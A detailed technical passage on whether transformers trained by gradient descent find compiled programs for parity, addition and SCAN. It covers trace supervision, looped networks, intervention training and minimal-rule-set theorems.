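In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even ones. The network subtracts the second head's result from the first head's. When $n$ is even, the difference at the marker is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

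where $c$ is a positive constant that determines how unequal the attention is. The formula for odd $n$ is messier but has the same sign. A positive $s$ means an odd number of ones.

For the string 1, 0, 1, $n$ is 4 and $k$ is 2. The network marks position 2, which is even, so $s$ is negative. With $c = 1$, $s$ is about $-0.095$, and the output layer turns this into a probability of 0.476 that the count is odd. Since this is below one half, the answer is "even".

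The same construction works for strings of any length, but its margin quickly becomes tiny as they get longer. With $n = 1000$ and an odd count, the network gives "odd" a probability of about 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak tested it on strings of up to 1,000 bits and found no errors, yet the cross-entropy rose towards 1 bit per string, the same as random guessing. Adding layer normalization let them make the cross-entropy as low as they liked, but only by setting its small stabilizing constant to zero, which is never done in practice.

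The construction also needs more numerical precision as strings get longer, because the network has to distinguish $k/n$ from $(k+1)/n$. Another drawback is that the position value $i/n$ changes with the length of the string. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) avoids this with a three-layer construction. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* adds a four-layer construction that uses ordinary softmax attention and also works when each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

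Chiang and Cholak then tried to train a network to compute parity. It had the same number of layers and heads as their construction and the same position values, but random initial weights. Neither this network nor the many variations they tried learned the task, but ALTA's networks were all perfect within the training range. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Chiang and Cholak's network was far smaller, with 16 dimensions in the residual stream and 64 hidden units per layer, compared with 512 and 2,048 in ALTA's.

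To see why their own solution was so hard to find, Chiang and Cholak varied only the weight that computes $k/n$ in a version with layer normalization. The network performed perfectly when this weight had its correct value of 1. On either side of 1, the loss oscillated so rapidly that gradient descent would have trouble recovering the solution even after a small disturbance to the weight.

The oscillation comes from the arithmetic of the construction. If the weight is 1.02 and the string has 50 ones, the network looks up position $1.02 \times 50 = 51$ and gives the opposite answer. At 1.04 it looks up position 52 and is correct again. With more ones, a smaller change in the weight flips the answer. The slope at any one point therefore gives almost no indication of where the correct value lies. The plot covers only weights near the solution, with every other weight already correct, so it can't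 explain what happens during training from a random start.

### SCAN

Shaw and colleagues tested whether extra depth would help on SCAN, the task of translating commands into actions. Their compiled program uses up to 512 layers. They trained encoder-decoder transformers, in which one stack of layers reads the command and another produces the actions. Each stack had up to 256 layers when the layers shared weights. Without sharing, they ran out of memory beyond 64. They trained each network for 100,000 steps.

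All the networks fitted the training set, even those with only two layers per stack, but none got more than 13% right on the test sets. The accuracies for networks with shared weights and relative positions were as follows.

| Test split | 2 layers | 6 layers | 64 layers | 256 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| MCD1 | 5% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| MCD2 | 9% | 13% | 4% | 3% |
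| MCD3 | 12% | 12% | 7% | 3% |

Adding layers didn't help, and if anything did slight harm. Shaw and colleagues mention earlier work by Ontañón and colleagues that found some benefit from extra shared layers on the length split, but it tested no more than six layers. Two layers are enough to fit the training examples, so some shallow procedure must fit them too. Shaw and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the parser because it favours procedures that need few layers.

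The SCAN networks are a less fair test of gradient descent than the 40-layer parity network. The compiled program repeats one layer up to 512 times, while a trained network with 256 layers in each stack repeats one layer 256 times and then a different layer 256 times. The compiled program also has 13 attention heads, and the trained networks had 8 per layer. It isn't clear that any of them could have represented the program as written. The results are good evidence that depth alone doesn't produce generalization on SCAN, but weaker evidence that gradient descent fails to find a solution the networks could represent.

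### Matching the number of loops to the length

The 40-layer parity network applied the same layer 40 times to every string, whether it had 3 bits or 30. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) made the number of repetitions depend on the string's length in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, and got a very different result.

They first wrote a parity program much like the sequential one. Each loop shifts the input one place and updates a running answer, so a string of $n$ bits takes $n$ loops. They then trained a small stack of layers from random weights by applying it $n$ times to each $n$-bit string and comparing only the final output with the correct answer. After training on strings of up to 20 bits, the network was nearly perfect on strings of more than 40.

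Fan and colleagues gave their networks no intermediate values, but they did give them the number of loops, which is more than ALTA's networks received. The loop count helps constrain the weights, because the same layers have to produce the right answer after 7 loops for a 7-bit string, after 8 loops for an 8-bit string, and so on up to 20. Learning one reusable step is a natural way to do this for every length.

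It's hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the loop count, because Fan and colleagues also left out position encodings, added the original input again at every loop, and began training with the shortest strings. One of their comparison networks repeated its layers 20 times regardless of length and did worse, but 20 loops are too few to process a longer string one bit at a time. The result does show that training from a random start can produce a shared layer that keeps working on parity for strings much longer than those used in training.

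The method also worked for binary addition. Networks trained on numbers of fewer than 20 digits were almost perfect on numbers 10 digits longer than the training maximum, where standard training failed. Fan and colleagues' addition program takes $n+1$ loops for $n$-digit numbers, but they trained the networks with $n$ loops. The networks therefore can't have learned to execute exactly one step of that program per loop, even though their answers were almost always right.

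Parity shows a similar discrepancy on much longer strings. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained three networks on parity with Fan and colleagues' schedule of one loop per bit, again on strings of up to 20 bits. On strings of 101 to 500 bits, the networks' average accuracies were 35%, 44% and 45%. Scores below 50% are possible because a wrong padding symbol after the answer also counted as an error.

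The networks still produced the correct answers but tended to do so at the wrong loop. In one network the answers came about one loop too early for every 100 bits of length, and in the other two they came increasingly late as the length grew. A network that advanced exactly one bit per loop wouldn't drift. The error has little effect at 40 bits but makes the answer wrong at 400. These networks received the input only at the first loop, so the drift may be smaller in Fan and colleagues' version, which adds the input again at every loop.

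Sharing weights across loops doesn't force a network to do the same thing in every loop. Wu and colleagues trained 12 networks with eight loops to follow a path through a graph for eight steps, supervising only the final answer. Judging by the most common prediction after each loop, five of them moved one step per loop. Two others moved two steps per loop and then stayed at the destination.

Looped networks can also fail just outside the training range. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) trains the same type of looped transformer as Fan and colleagues, but on expressions with one or two levels of nesting, including arithmetic and Boolean logic. Networks that reached at least 95% accuracy at both levels fell towards chance from the third level on, while the paper's own specially constructed transformer remained exact. The failure may be partly due to a weaker training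 signal, since two levels of nesting provide far less variety than 20 different lengths.

Another approach is to build the sequential order into the architecture. The network in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) feeds its final internal state back in at every token, so the chain of computation grows with the input even though the network has only eight layers. Trained on parity, it generalizes to inputs far longer than those it was trained on, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer does no better than chance on them. The network loses this advantage when the feedback is removed.

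## Training on the program's intermediate steps

End-to-end training does not constrain the steps between the input and the answer. A known program determines what value every variable should hold at each step. A record of these values during a run is called a trace, and trace supervision trains the model to reproduce it. Shaw and colleagues tried this with their three parity programs, using the same strings of up to 20 bits as in end-to-end training.

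### How ALTA's trace supervision works

The researchers ran each program in the ALTA interpreter on every training string and recorded the value of every variable at every position, before and after each layer's MLP. They then converted these records into vectors using the compiler's encoding. This produced many pairs, each containing an MLP input and the output the program requires.

In the earlier run on 1, 0, 1, the first layer's MLP sets position 1's `parity` to 1, marks the position as done and empties the two copied values. With the variables in that run's order (`parity`, `parity_left`, `done`, `done_left`), the training pair is

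$$(1,0,\ 0,1,\ 1,0,\ 0,1) \;\rightarrow\; (0,1,\ 0,0,\ 0,1,\ 0,0)$$

Shaw and colleagues trained an MLP $f_\theta$ on these pairs alone, using the squared error between its output and the target $t$:

$$L(\theta) = \sum \lVert f_\theta(z + \varepsilon) - t \rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the input vector and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a running network, the MLP's inputs are never exactly 0 or 1, and the noise made the MLP tolerate these small errors. Finally, they placed the trained MLP in a transformer whose other weights all came from the compiler, and tested the whole network on parity.

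| Program that supplied the traces | Up to 20 bits | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential (Relative) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sequential (Absolute) | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Sum + Modulo | 100% | 78% | 50% |

The network trained on traces from Sequential (Relative) made no errors on strings of up to 40 bits. The 40-layer network with shared weights and relative positions, trained only on the answers, scored 54% on the longer strings. Networks trained on traces from the other two programs failed because short strings never use some of the parts those programs need for longer strings or higher counts.

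The three MLPs were trained under different conditions, so the table is not a controlled comparison of how easy the programs are to learn. For Sequential (Relative), two hidden layers of 128 units and 50,000 steps were enough. The other two used four hidden layers of 4,096 units, a different optimizer and a learning rate one hundredth as large, and Sum + Modulo took 400,000 steps. Shaw and colleagues chose these settings to make sure that each MLP could fit its training set. All three reached 100% on the training lengths, so the failures on longer strings don't come from an MLP that was too small to learn its task.

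They also changed Sum + Modulo for this experiment so that it stores the number of ones as a categorical variable, because the MLP learned parity more easily from a category than from a real number. The averages for 19 and 20 ones, 0.050 and about 0.048, differ by much less than the training noise, whereas one-hot counts are always the same distance apart.

### What the MLP did not have to learn

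In Shaw and colleagues' trace supervision, the compiler has already fixed how the network represents each variable and which positions each attention head attends to, and every step has its own correct answer. The MLP is trained outside the transformer, and no error signal crosses from one layer to another. In end-to-end training, an error in the first of 40 layers affects the loss only through the 39 layers after it, and the gradient has to pass back through all of them.

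For Sequential (Relative), the MLP has only a 12-case table left to learn, apart from the start marker, which has no left neighbour. Four two-valued variables have 16 possible combinations, but four of these never occur because a finished position always has a finished left neighbour.

Even so, the perfect score required more than fitting this table. On a 40-bit string, the network applies the MLP about 40 times, each time starting from the previous output, so small errors could build up. Training found a step function accurate enough to repeat about twice as many times as any training string requires, but a test that stops at 40 bits can't rule out drift that appears only after hundreds of steps.

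The experiment therefore shows that gradient descent can learn the program's step function from its traces. It does not show that a whole transformer would find the program, because it did not test whether training could find the encoding and attention. It also does not show that the MLP learned the seven rules in the form the compiler writes them. The compiled MLP needs seven hidden units, and the trained one had 256, spread over two layers.

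Shaw and colleagues suggest a version without compiled parts. Training would only require that a linear classifier can read each variable from the residual stream, so the network could learn its own encoding instead of using prescribed vectors. They also wonder whether a network trained this way on known programs would then do better on tasks for which nobody has a program, but they tested neither idea.

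### Supervising a whole network

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried something close to the first idea in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*. They trained a transformer with repeated layers to solve arithmetic problems laid out as graphs. Some nodes hold numbers from 0 to 22, and each of the others adds, subtracts or multiplies the values of earlier nodes and keeps the remainder after division by 23. For example, a node that multiplies 6 by 14 gets 84 and keeps 15. The network must find the value of every node, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

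Altabaa and colleagues trained a network on a task whose natural algorithm works through a graph one level at a time, and they used the algorithm's steps to supervise the network's internal states. None of the weights came from a compiler. They trained on graphs of up to 32 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 128, repeating the layers more times for larger graphs. The network generalized perfectly to graphs several times larger than those in training.

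That result combined supervision with three other ingredients: the number of repetitions depended on the size of the problem, an error-correction mechanism let the network recover from mistakes, and a "discrete bottleneck" forced the internal state back onto a fixed set of symbols. Like ALTA's one-hot encoding, the bottleneck keeps values in the same form however many times the layers repeat. The network learned its own attention and its own step, but its design still provided much of the structure that a compiler would have supplied.

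Much less supervision can be enough. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) supervised a single intermediate quantity in an otherwise ordinary transformer that had to multiply two four-digit numbers. Under standard training, a network with two layers and four heads per layer got about 81% of the individual digits right but fewer than 1% of the products, and a 12-layer network did no better. Another network with the same number of layers and heads as the smaller one reached 100% after training that began with written-out steps, so the architecture was not the obstacle.

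Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0. To get digit $k$ of the product, one adds up all the digit products that belong in that column, plus the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column before:

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat{c}_k / 10 \rfloor$$

For 12 × 34, the first column gives $2 \times 4 = 8$. The second gives $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4 = 10$, so the network should write 0 and carry 1. The third gives $1 \times 3 + 1 = 4$, so the product is 408. The running sum $\hat{c}_k$ is useful to supervise because it contains both the digit to write and the carry.

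Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to two of the attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict $\hat{c}_k$ at the position of each output digit. They added its average squared error to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Unlike in ALTA's trace supervision, the gradient of this extra term passes back through the readout into the attention heads and the layer below. With the term added, the two-layer network got 99% of the products right. With or without it, the network first learned the easiest digits, which are the two rightmost and the leftmost. Under standard training it learned one more digit and then stalled on the middle four, while the network trained with running sums kept learning digits inwards until it got all eight right.

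According to Bai and colleagues, standard training gets stuck in a local optimum that lacks the necessary connections between distant digits. Their loss curves do level off, and accuracy was no better after 60 passes through the data than after 13. But the curves could look the same if training were on a plateau that it would eventually leave. They also cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% with ordinary fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that scale doesn't help.

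*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) rejects the explanation. It argues that digits are far apart only because the usual format puts them in a line. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. The 99% result still stands, and the grid is a second way to fix the same failure. Both fixes require a person who understands multiplication, to choose the target value in the first case and the layout in the second.

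### Copying a compiled network into a language model

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, used the complete internal state of a compiled network as a training target. They wrote three RASP programs and compiled them with Tracr. One adds two numbers, and another counts the letter "x" in a sequence. The third checks separately whether each of three bracket types balances, so "[(])" counts as balanced.

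They then trained GPT-2-large, an already pretrained language model, to reproduce the compiled network's residual stream. A linear map, trained along with the model, translated GPT-2's residual stream into the compiled one, so the model could store the variables in whatever directions it liked. For a compiled network with $k$ layers, the loss for this part was

$$L_{\text{ALG}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=0}^{k} \left(1 - \cos(h^i_{\text{mapped}}, h^i_{\text{compiled}})\right)$$

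Two further terms rewarded correct answers and kept the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the original model's. Vergara-Browne and Soto also wanted the model to rely on the program's variables, so after the last supervised layer they replaced everything else in the residual stream with the corresponding part from another training example.

On new examples of the kind used in training, the model trained on intermediate steps scored 99.9% on brackets, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition. Fine-tuning on answers alone gave higher scores of 100%, 99.8% and 99.7%. Inputs unlike the training examples are a better test, especially those the compiled program would get right.

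| Task | Unfamiliar input | Compiled program can solve it | Tracr-Injection | Answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | One bracket missing | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets | Three times as long | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets | A fourth type of bracket | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Addition | Carries through every digit, as in 299 + 1 | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition | Four-digit numbers | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |
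| Addition | Decimals | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Counting | Only the letter "x" | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting | "z" in place of "y" | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Counting | Three times as long | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |

If GPT-2 were running the programs, it would get every row marked "Yes" right, but replacing one irrelevant letter with another cut its counting accuracy from 99.2% to 4.6%. The bracket results are much better, but two of the three high scores are on inputs the compiled program can't handle, so they can't come from running that program faithfully. Vergara-Browne and Soto used only one random seed, and they acknowledge that the model doesn't seem to represent the same variables on inputs very different from those in training.

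There is some evidence that the model uses the copied variables within the training range. On the bracket task, adding noise to the directions that encode them reduced accuracy much more than adding the same amount of noise to random directions. This shows that the directions matter, but it is far from showing that each variable has the same role in the model as in the program.

### Swapping values to test what they do

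A linear map can sometimes read a value from a network that doesn't use that value to get its answer. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) therefore trained networks on what happens when a value changes. Their method, interchange intervention training, assigns each variable of a known program to some part of the network. It then takes two inputs, a base and a source. The network processes the base, but with the chosen part set to the value it had on the source. Running the program with the same swap gives the network's target output.

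Suppose the program computes parity sequentially, the base input is 1, 0, 1 and the source input is 0, 0, 1. After the first layer, position 1 (counting from 0) holds a running parity of 1 for the base and 0 for the source. If the source's 0 replaces the 1 in the base run, position 2 combines it with its own 1, and the final answer changes from "even" to "odd". The same swap need not change the answer of a network that counts the ones in the input instead.

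With $C$ for the program, $N$ for the network, $V$ for the variable and $\Pi(V)$ for the part of the network assigned to it, the loss adds up the errors over pairs of base $b$ and source $s$:

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(C, b, s, V),\ \text{IntInv}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

$\text{IntInv}$ is the output after the swap. The method specifies where the network must store a variable but not how to encode it. Gradients flow back from the output through both runs. If the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the swapped variable affects the network's output exactly as it does the program's.

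Geiger and colleagues show how easily correct answers can hide the wrong internal structure. Their smallest example has to decide whether two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both true (1) or not. It has one unit for each input and answers "true" if the two units add up to more than 1:

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The network is right on all four possible inputs. When the base is $(0, 1)$ and $h_1$ is set to 0.45, its value on the source $(1, 0)$, both variables are true in the program, but the network's units add up to only 0.95 and it outputs "false". Each unit contains a little of the other's input, and the network depends on it. Of the 32 possible swaps, 26 (81.25%) gave the right output. After a single training update on one of the failures, all 32 did.

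In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) applied a stricter version to 85 programs compiled with Tracr. They wanted test cases for interpretability methods, with known algorithms but more natural weights than a compiler produces. For each program they trained a new transformer, usually with more attention heads than the compiled one. They assigned each compiled head to a random head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each compiled MLP to that layer's MLP.

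The original method swaps only the parts that correspond to something in the program, so a spare head can contribute to the answer undetected. Gupta and colleagues found this even in networks that passed every test on the assigned parts. Their version also swaps the spare parts and penalizes any change in the output. They trained each network until it passed both kinds of swap on 100% of held-out examples.

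These networks come closer than any of the others to showing that training can find a known program. Nothing in them was compiled, but they implement the same algorithm as the compiled network, with the same heads and MLPs doing the same jobs. Their weights are different, however. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plotted, the distribution of MLP weights looked like that of a normally trained network, while most of Tracr's weights are zero.

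The perfect scores are limited evidence. Gupta and colleagues set the strength of the extra penalty separately for each task and kept training until the networks passed, so 100% was a condition for inclusion in the benchmark, not a success rate. The held-out examples came from the same distribution as the training examples. Setting the spare parts to zero, instead of swapping their values, did change the outputs. This may mean that the networks don't implement the programs entirely faithfully, though many researchers consider this test unreliable. RASP has no variable-length loops, so none of the 85 programs poses the problem of the sequential parity program, whose number of steps grows with the input.

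### Writing the steps out

A network that produces one token at a time can also learn to write a trace of intermediate results before its answer. Researchers call this trace a scratchpad or chain of thought. For the string 1, 0, 1, the network could write the running parities 1, 1, 0, the last of which is the answer.

Training on such texts is much like ALTA's trace supervision. Each written step has its own target, and during training the network computes that step from the correct earlier steps. Choosing a token also turns an approximate result into an exact symbol, so small errors can't build up, though a wrong token stays in the text for all later steps to use. The main difference is that the network has to learn where in the text to find the values it needs.

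Shaw and colleagues note that earlier successes on parity relied on scratchpads, and that length generalization on addition required carefully designed written steps. But they also point out that writing the steps takes extra computation, and that gradients can't pass through the choice of a token, so training on the final answer alone usually can't teach a network what to write. A scratchpad also changes the question, since a network that writes out its steps doesn't have to find the compiled solution.

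Training a transformer to write out its intermediate steps does not guarantee that it learns a general procedure. Altabaa and colleagues also trained transformers to write out their calculations on the graph problems. These networks did well on graphs of the training size and could handle somewhat larger ones, but their accuracy fell quickly as the graphs grew.

A trace can also be used early in training and then gradually removed. Bai and colleagues trained their perfect multiplication network this way, using a method called implicit chain of thought, developed by Yuntian Deng and colleagues. At first, each training example included a full written calculation before the answer. For 12 × 34, the calculation would be 48 + 360, with the running total 408. After each pass through the data, the method removed eight more tokens from the start of the calculation, until only the question and the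 answer remained. The network converged after 13 passes and got all 1,000 test products right without writing out any intermediate steps.

This network doesn't seem to have kept the algorithm it was shown, which multiplies the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time. As far as Bai and colleagues could reconstruct, its first layer instead collects pairs of single digits and stores their products at various positions, and its second layer retrieves the products that belong to each column of the answer. The network they trained with running sums does something similar, but it also has a head that attends to all the necessary digits at once.

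By the end, the implicit chain of thought network was training on the same kind of examples as the standard one, which didn't include a trace, and it kept the solution it had already found. Standard training had no way to reach that solution from a random start.

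## Whether the training data determine the program

Even with trace supervision, training failed for two of the three parity programs on strings outside the training range. Shaw and colleagues can predict such failures without training anything. They run the program on the training inputs, delete everything the run never uses, and check whether the rest still works on the test inputs.

### Minimal rule sets

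Running a program on a training set produces a collection of MLP inputs, one for every position at every layer. A set of transition rules is minimal with respect to this collection if it passes two tests:

- Removing any single rule changes the output for at least one of the inputs.
- Removing any single condition from any rule also changes the output for at least one of them.

One rule of the sequential parity program sets `parity` to 1 if `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1, `parity_left` = 1 and `parity` = 0. If the training strings contained only 0s, `parity_left` would never be 1 and the rule would never apply. Removing the rule would not change the program's answers on the training set, so the data would contain no evidence for it.

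A condition that the training data make unnecessary is harder to spot. Suppose the training strings have at most two bits. In the version with position numbers, position 0 starts out finished and acts as its own left neighbour, so every position has `done_left` = 1 and the network halts after at most one layer. The condition `done_left` = 1 makes no difference on these strings, but it does on longer ones. If every rule omitted it, each position would compare its own bit with its left neighbour's original bit and stop. For 1, 0, 1, the last position would compare 1 with 0 and answer "odd", although the string has two 1s.

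### The two theorems

To connect minimality with training, Shaw and colleagues analyse a loss that compares an MLP's outputs with those of the compiled MLP. Let $z^n$ be the $n$th MLP input, $\theta$ the weights ($W_1$, $b$ and $W_2$), and $\hat\theta$ the compiled weights. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_n \lVert f(\theta, z^n) - f(\hat\theta, z^n) \rVert_1 + \alpha\left(\lVert W_1 \rVert_1 + \lVert b \rVert_1 + \lVert W_2 \rVert_1\right)$$

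where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of all the entries. The first term is the reconstruction error, which is zero at the compiled weights. The second is a penalty on large weights, with a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

According to the theorems, the compiled weights are a strict coordinate-wise local minimum of the loss if and only if the rule set is minimal. At such a minimum, slightly changing any single weight in either direction raises the loss while the others stay fixed.

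The proof compares two forces on each weight. The penalty pulls every nonzero weight toward zero with a force of $\alpha$. The reconstruction error holds a weight in place only if some training example depends on that weight.

The parity rule writes its new value through a weight of 1 in $W_2$. If the rule applies to one training example, changing this weight by $\varepsilon$ adds $|\varepsilon|$ to the error and reduces the penalty by at most $\alpha|\varepsilon|$. Since $\alpha$ is less than 1, a single example is enough to keep the weight at 1. If the rule applies to no training example, its hidden unit is always 0 during training and the weight has no effect on the outputs. Only the penalty then depends on the weight, so the loss falls as the weight shrinks, and that part of the rule is gone once the weight reaches zero.

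To determine the rule's bias of −3, the training data must include examples where all four conditions hold and examples where exactly three hold. When all four hold, the hidden unit receives exactly 1. Lowering the bias to −3.01 reduces this to 0.99, so the rule no longer makes its full change. When exactly three hold, the unit receives exactly 0. Raising the bias to −2.99 increases this to 0.01, so the rule applies slightly when it shouldn't. Minimality guarantees both kinds of example, because we could remove the rule if it never applied, and we could remove one of its conditions if no example failed exactly one of them.

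The weights in $W_1$ that equal 1 can't move, because lowering one weakens the rule on the examples where it applies and raising one increases the penalty. The weights that equal 0 can't move either, because any change increases the penalty and can't reduce the error, which is already as low as it can be.

Shaw and colleagues note that both theorems also hold for a penalty on squared weights if $\alpha$ is small enough. For the parity rules, whose largest parameter in absolute value is the bias of −3, $\alpha$ has to be below 1/6.

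The choice of reconstruction error matters more. The trace-trained MLPs minimized squared error, so a small deviation $\varepsilon$ adds only $\varepsilon^2$ to the error. Close to the compiled weights, this increase is smaller than the reduction in the penalty. A weight of 1 in $W_2$ whose rule applies to $n$ examples would then settle at $1 - \alpha/(2n)$ if the other weights stayed fixed. With thousands of examples the difference is negligible in practice, but the compiled weights are no longer exactly at the minimum.

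The theorems also cover only a single MLP that receives correct inputs from the traces, and only categorical variables. They leave out the rules that empty the attention outputs, which are four of the seven parity rules. Shaw and colleagues leave the attention weights, the embeddings and end-to-end training to future work.

### Moving one weight at a time

The word "coordinate-wise" is a serious restriction, because gradient descent changes all the weights at once. A function of two variables shows how much this can matter:

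$$f(x, y) = 2|x - y| - |x + y|$$

At the origin, $f$ is 0. Moving along either axis raises it, since $f(x, 0) = |x|$ and $f(0, y) = |y|$, so the origin is a strict coordinate-wise local minimum. But along the diagonal $x = y$, the first term vanishes and $f(x, x) = -2|x|$, so $f$ decreases away from the origin. For example, $f$ is 0.1 at (0.1, 0) but −0.2 at (0.1, 0.1).

Gradient descent would not stay near the origin. Where $x > y > 0$, the function equals $x - 3y$, and a step of size $\eta$ moves the point by $\eta(-1, 3)$. Repeated steps soon take it across the diagonal, where the function equals $y - 3x$ and the next step is $\eta(3, -1)$. The two steps together move it by $\eta(2, 2)$, so gradient descent zigzags outward along the diagonal.

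Optimization methods that actually adjust one variable at a time can also get stuck at such points. *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2016) gives an example by Warga, $|x - y| - \min(x, y)$, where they get stuck at the origin even though the function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). *Pathwise coordinate optimization* (2007) found the same problem in the fused lasso, a statistical method that penalizes differences between neighbouring parameters. In a problem with 100 parameters, two neighbours stuck at −0.69 when the best value for both was −1.05. The remedy was to move neighbouring parameters together.

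The parity rule also has a diagonal. `done` is always either 0 or 1, so the network can test for `done` = 0 in two ways. The compiled unit starts from a bias of −3 and adds 1 if `done` = 0. It could instead start from −2 and subtract 1 if `done` = 1. The first form changes into the second as $t$ goes from 0 to 1 if the weight for `done` = 0 is $1 - t$, the weight for `done` = 1 is $-t$, and the bias is $-3 + t$. The unit receives the same total throughout, but the sum of the absolute values of the weights and bias falls from 7 to $7 - t$.

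The compiled parity weights are therefore not a local minimum of this loss, even with a minimal rule set. Gradient descent changes them, but in this case the new weights still apply the same rule to every input.

Reducing the penalty is harmful when it removes conditions that are unnecessary on the training data but needed for longer strings. On strings of at most two bits, the `done_left` condition always holds. If its weight falls from 1 to $1 - t$ while the bias rises from $-3$ to $-3 + t$, no output changes on the training data and the penalty falls by $2\alpha t$. At $t = 1$ the condition is gone. If the same happens in the other rules, the network gets the three-bit string 1, 0, 1 wrong.

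This case also shows an error in the proof that non-minimal rule sets don't give a coordinate-wise minimum. Shaw and colleagues argue that the weight of an unnecessary condition doesn't affect the reconstruction error. But lowering the `done_left` weight alone weakens the rule on the string 1, 0, where it should apply, and so raises the error. The two-bit strings also contain enough examples that changing any other weight alone raises the loss. The compiled weights are therefore a strict coordinate-wise local minimum even though the rule set isn't minimal. The argument works for rules that never apply, but when a condition is unnecessary, the weight and bias must change together to lower the loss.

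Shaw and colleagues chose the coordinate-wise definition because a full local minimum is difficult to establish. One reason is that piecewise linear functions have kinks, where the slope depends on the direction of movement and there may be very many directions to check. Tian and So (2023), in *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks*, prove that even testing for the absence of a downhill direction is co-NP-hard for such functions, so probably no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks* (2018) warns against ignoring kinks, since minima often lie exactly on them. A compiled MLP certainly sits on kinks, because its hidden units receive exactly 0 or exactly 1 on many examples. The problem can still be easy in particular cases, such as the parity rule, where one downhill direction is easy to find by hand.

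### The three parity programs on short strings

In practice, Shaw and colleagues use a simpler test than the definition. They run a program on the training inputs and remove every rule that never applies. They also restrict the embeddings to the symbols and positions that occur in training, and give everything else default values. They assume, without checking, that the remaining rules have no unnecessary conditions. They call the result the minimal version of the program.

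They applied the procedure to all three parity programs using training strings of up to 20 bits, then tested the minimal versions on strings of up to 40 bits.

| Program | What the training strings never use | Where the minimal version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential (Relative) | Nothing | Nowhere |
| Sequential (Absolute) | Embeddings of later positions | Strings of more than 20 bits |
| Sum + Modulo | Rules for more than 20 ones | Strings with more than 20 ones |

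Sequential (Relative) loses nothing because short strings already contain every case its rules distinguish.

The rules of Sequential (Absolute) are also unchanged, but all positions after the twentieth now start with the same default values. The attention heads can't distinguish these positions, so the program can no longer carry the parity from one position to the next.

In Sum + Modulo, the training data don't cover all the rules. A table for up to 40 ones would have 61 rules, counted the same way as the 31 rules for up to 20, and the training strings never use the additional 30.

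The networks trained on traces failed in the same places as the minimal versions. Shaw and colleagues plotted accuracy by length and by number of ones, and for each program the trained network's curve closely followed the minimal version's. This is a success for a test that involves no training, though it covers only three programs for one task.

The agreement is less straightforward for Sequential (Absolute). Its minimal version fails because the position vectors are missing, but the trace-trained network had all of them from the compiler. On a 30-bit string, the right attention heads fetched the right values, so the fault must have been in the MLP.

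The likely reason is that the MLP also received the position numbers as input. At position 25, one of its inputs was 1, but in training that input had never been more than random noise. The compiled rules ignore the input because their weights on it are zero. The trained MLP started with random weights on it, and little in training would have removed them. A penalty like the one in the theorems would push such weights toward zero, which might have been enough for the network to generalize. Shaw and colleagues list no such penalty among their training settings.

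The data were not really the problem for this MLP. The rules that the theorems cover do not refer to positions and are minimal on the short strings. The loss in the theorems had a coordinate-wise minimum that works at every length. The existence of such a minimum does not guarantee that training will reach it, and the actual training, which used a different loss and a larger MLP, ended somewhere else.

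For Sum + Modulo, the training data don't contain enough information to determine the program. The counts are one-hot, so training the MLP on the parity of 19 gives it no information about the parity of 21, and adding a penalty can't supply what is missing.

Minimality also gives a reason for restrictions that earlier work adopted on intuition. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* limited how its RASP programs could use position numbers and excluded the sum-and-modulo solution to parity, on the grounds that such programs would be hard to learn. Shaw and colleagues point out that the excluded programs are not minimal for training sets whose examples are limited in length.

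### Addition and SCAN

According to Shaw and colleagues, the minimal version of the addition program can add numbers of any length even when the training set contains only numbers of up to three digits. The program works on one column at a time, so the training set must include each combination of two digits and a carry, but not each length. Numbers without leading zeros need at least three digits to cover every combination. For instance, a column with two 0s and an incoming carry first occurs in sums such as 105 + 207.

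The result for SCAN is more surprising because its test commands differ so much from the training commands. Shaw and colleagues cut their parsing program down to the parts needed for each training set, and this minimal version still translated every test example correctly on the length split and the MCD splits. The test commands combine words in new ways, but the parser handles them with rules it already needs for the training commands.

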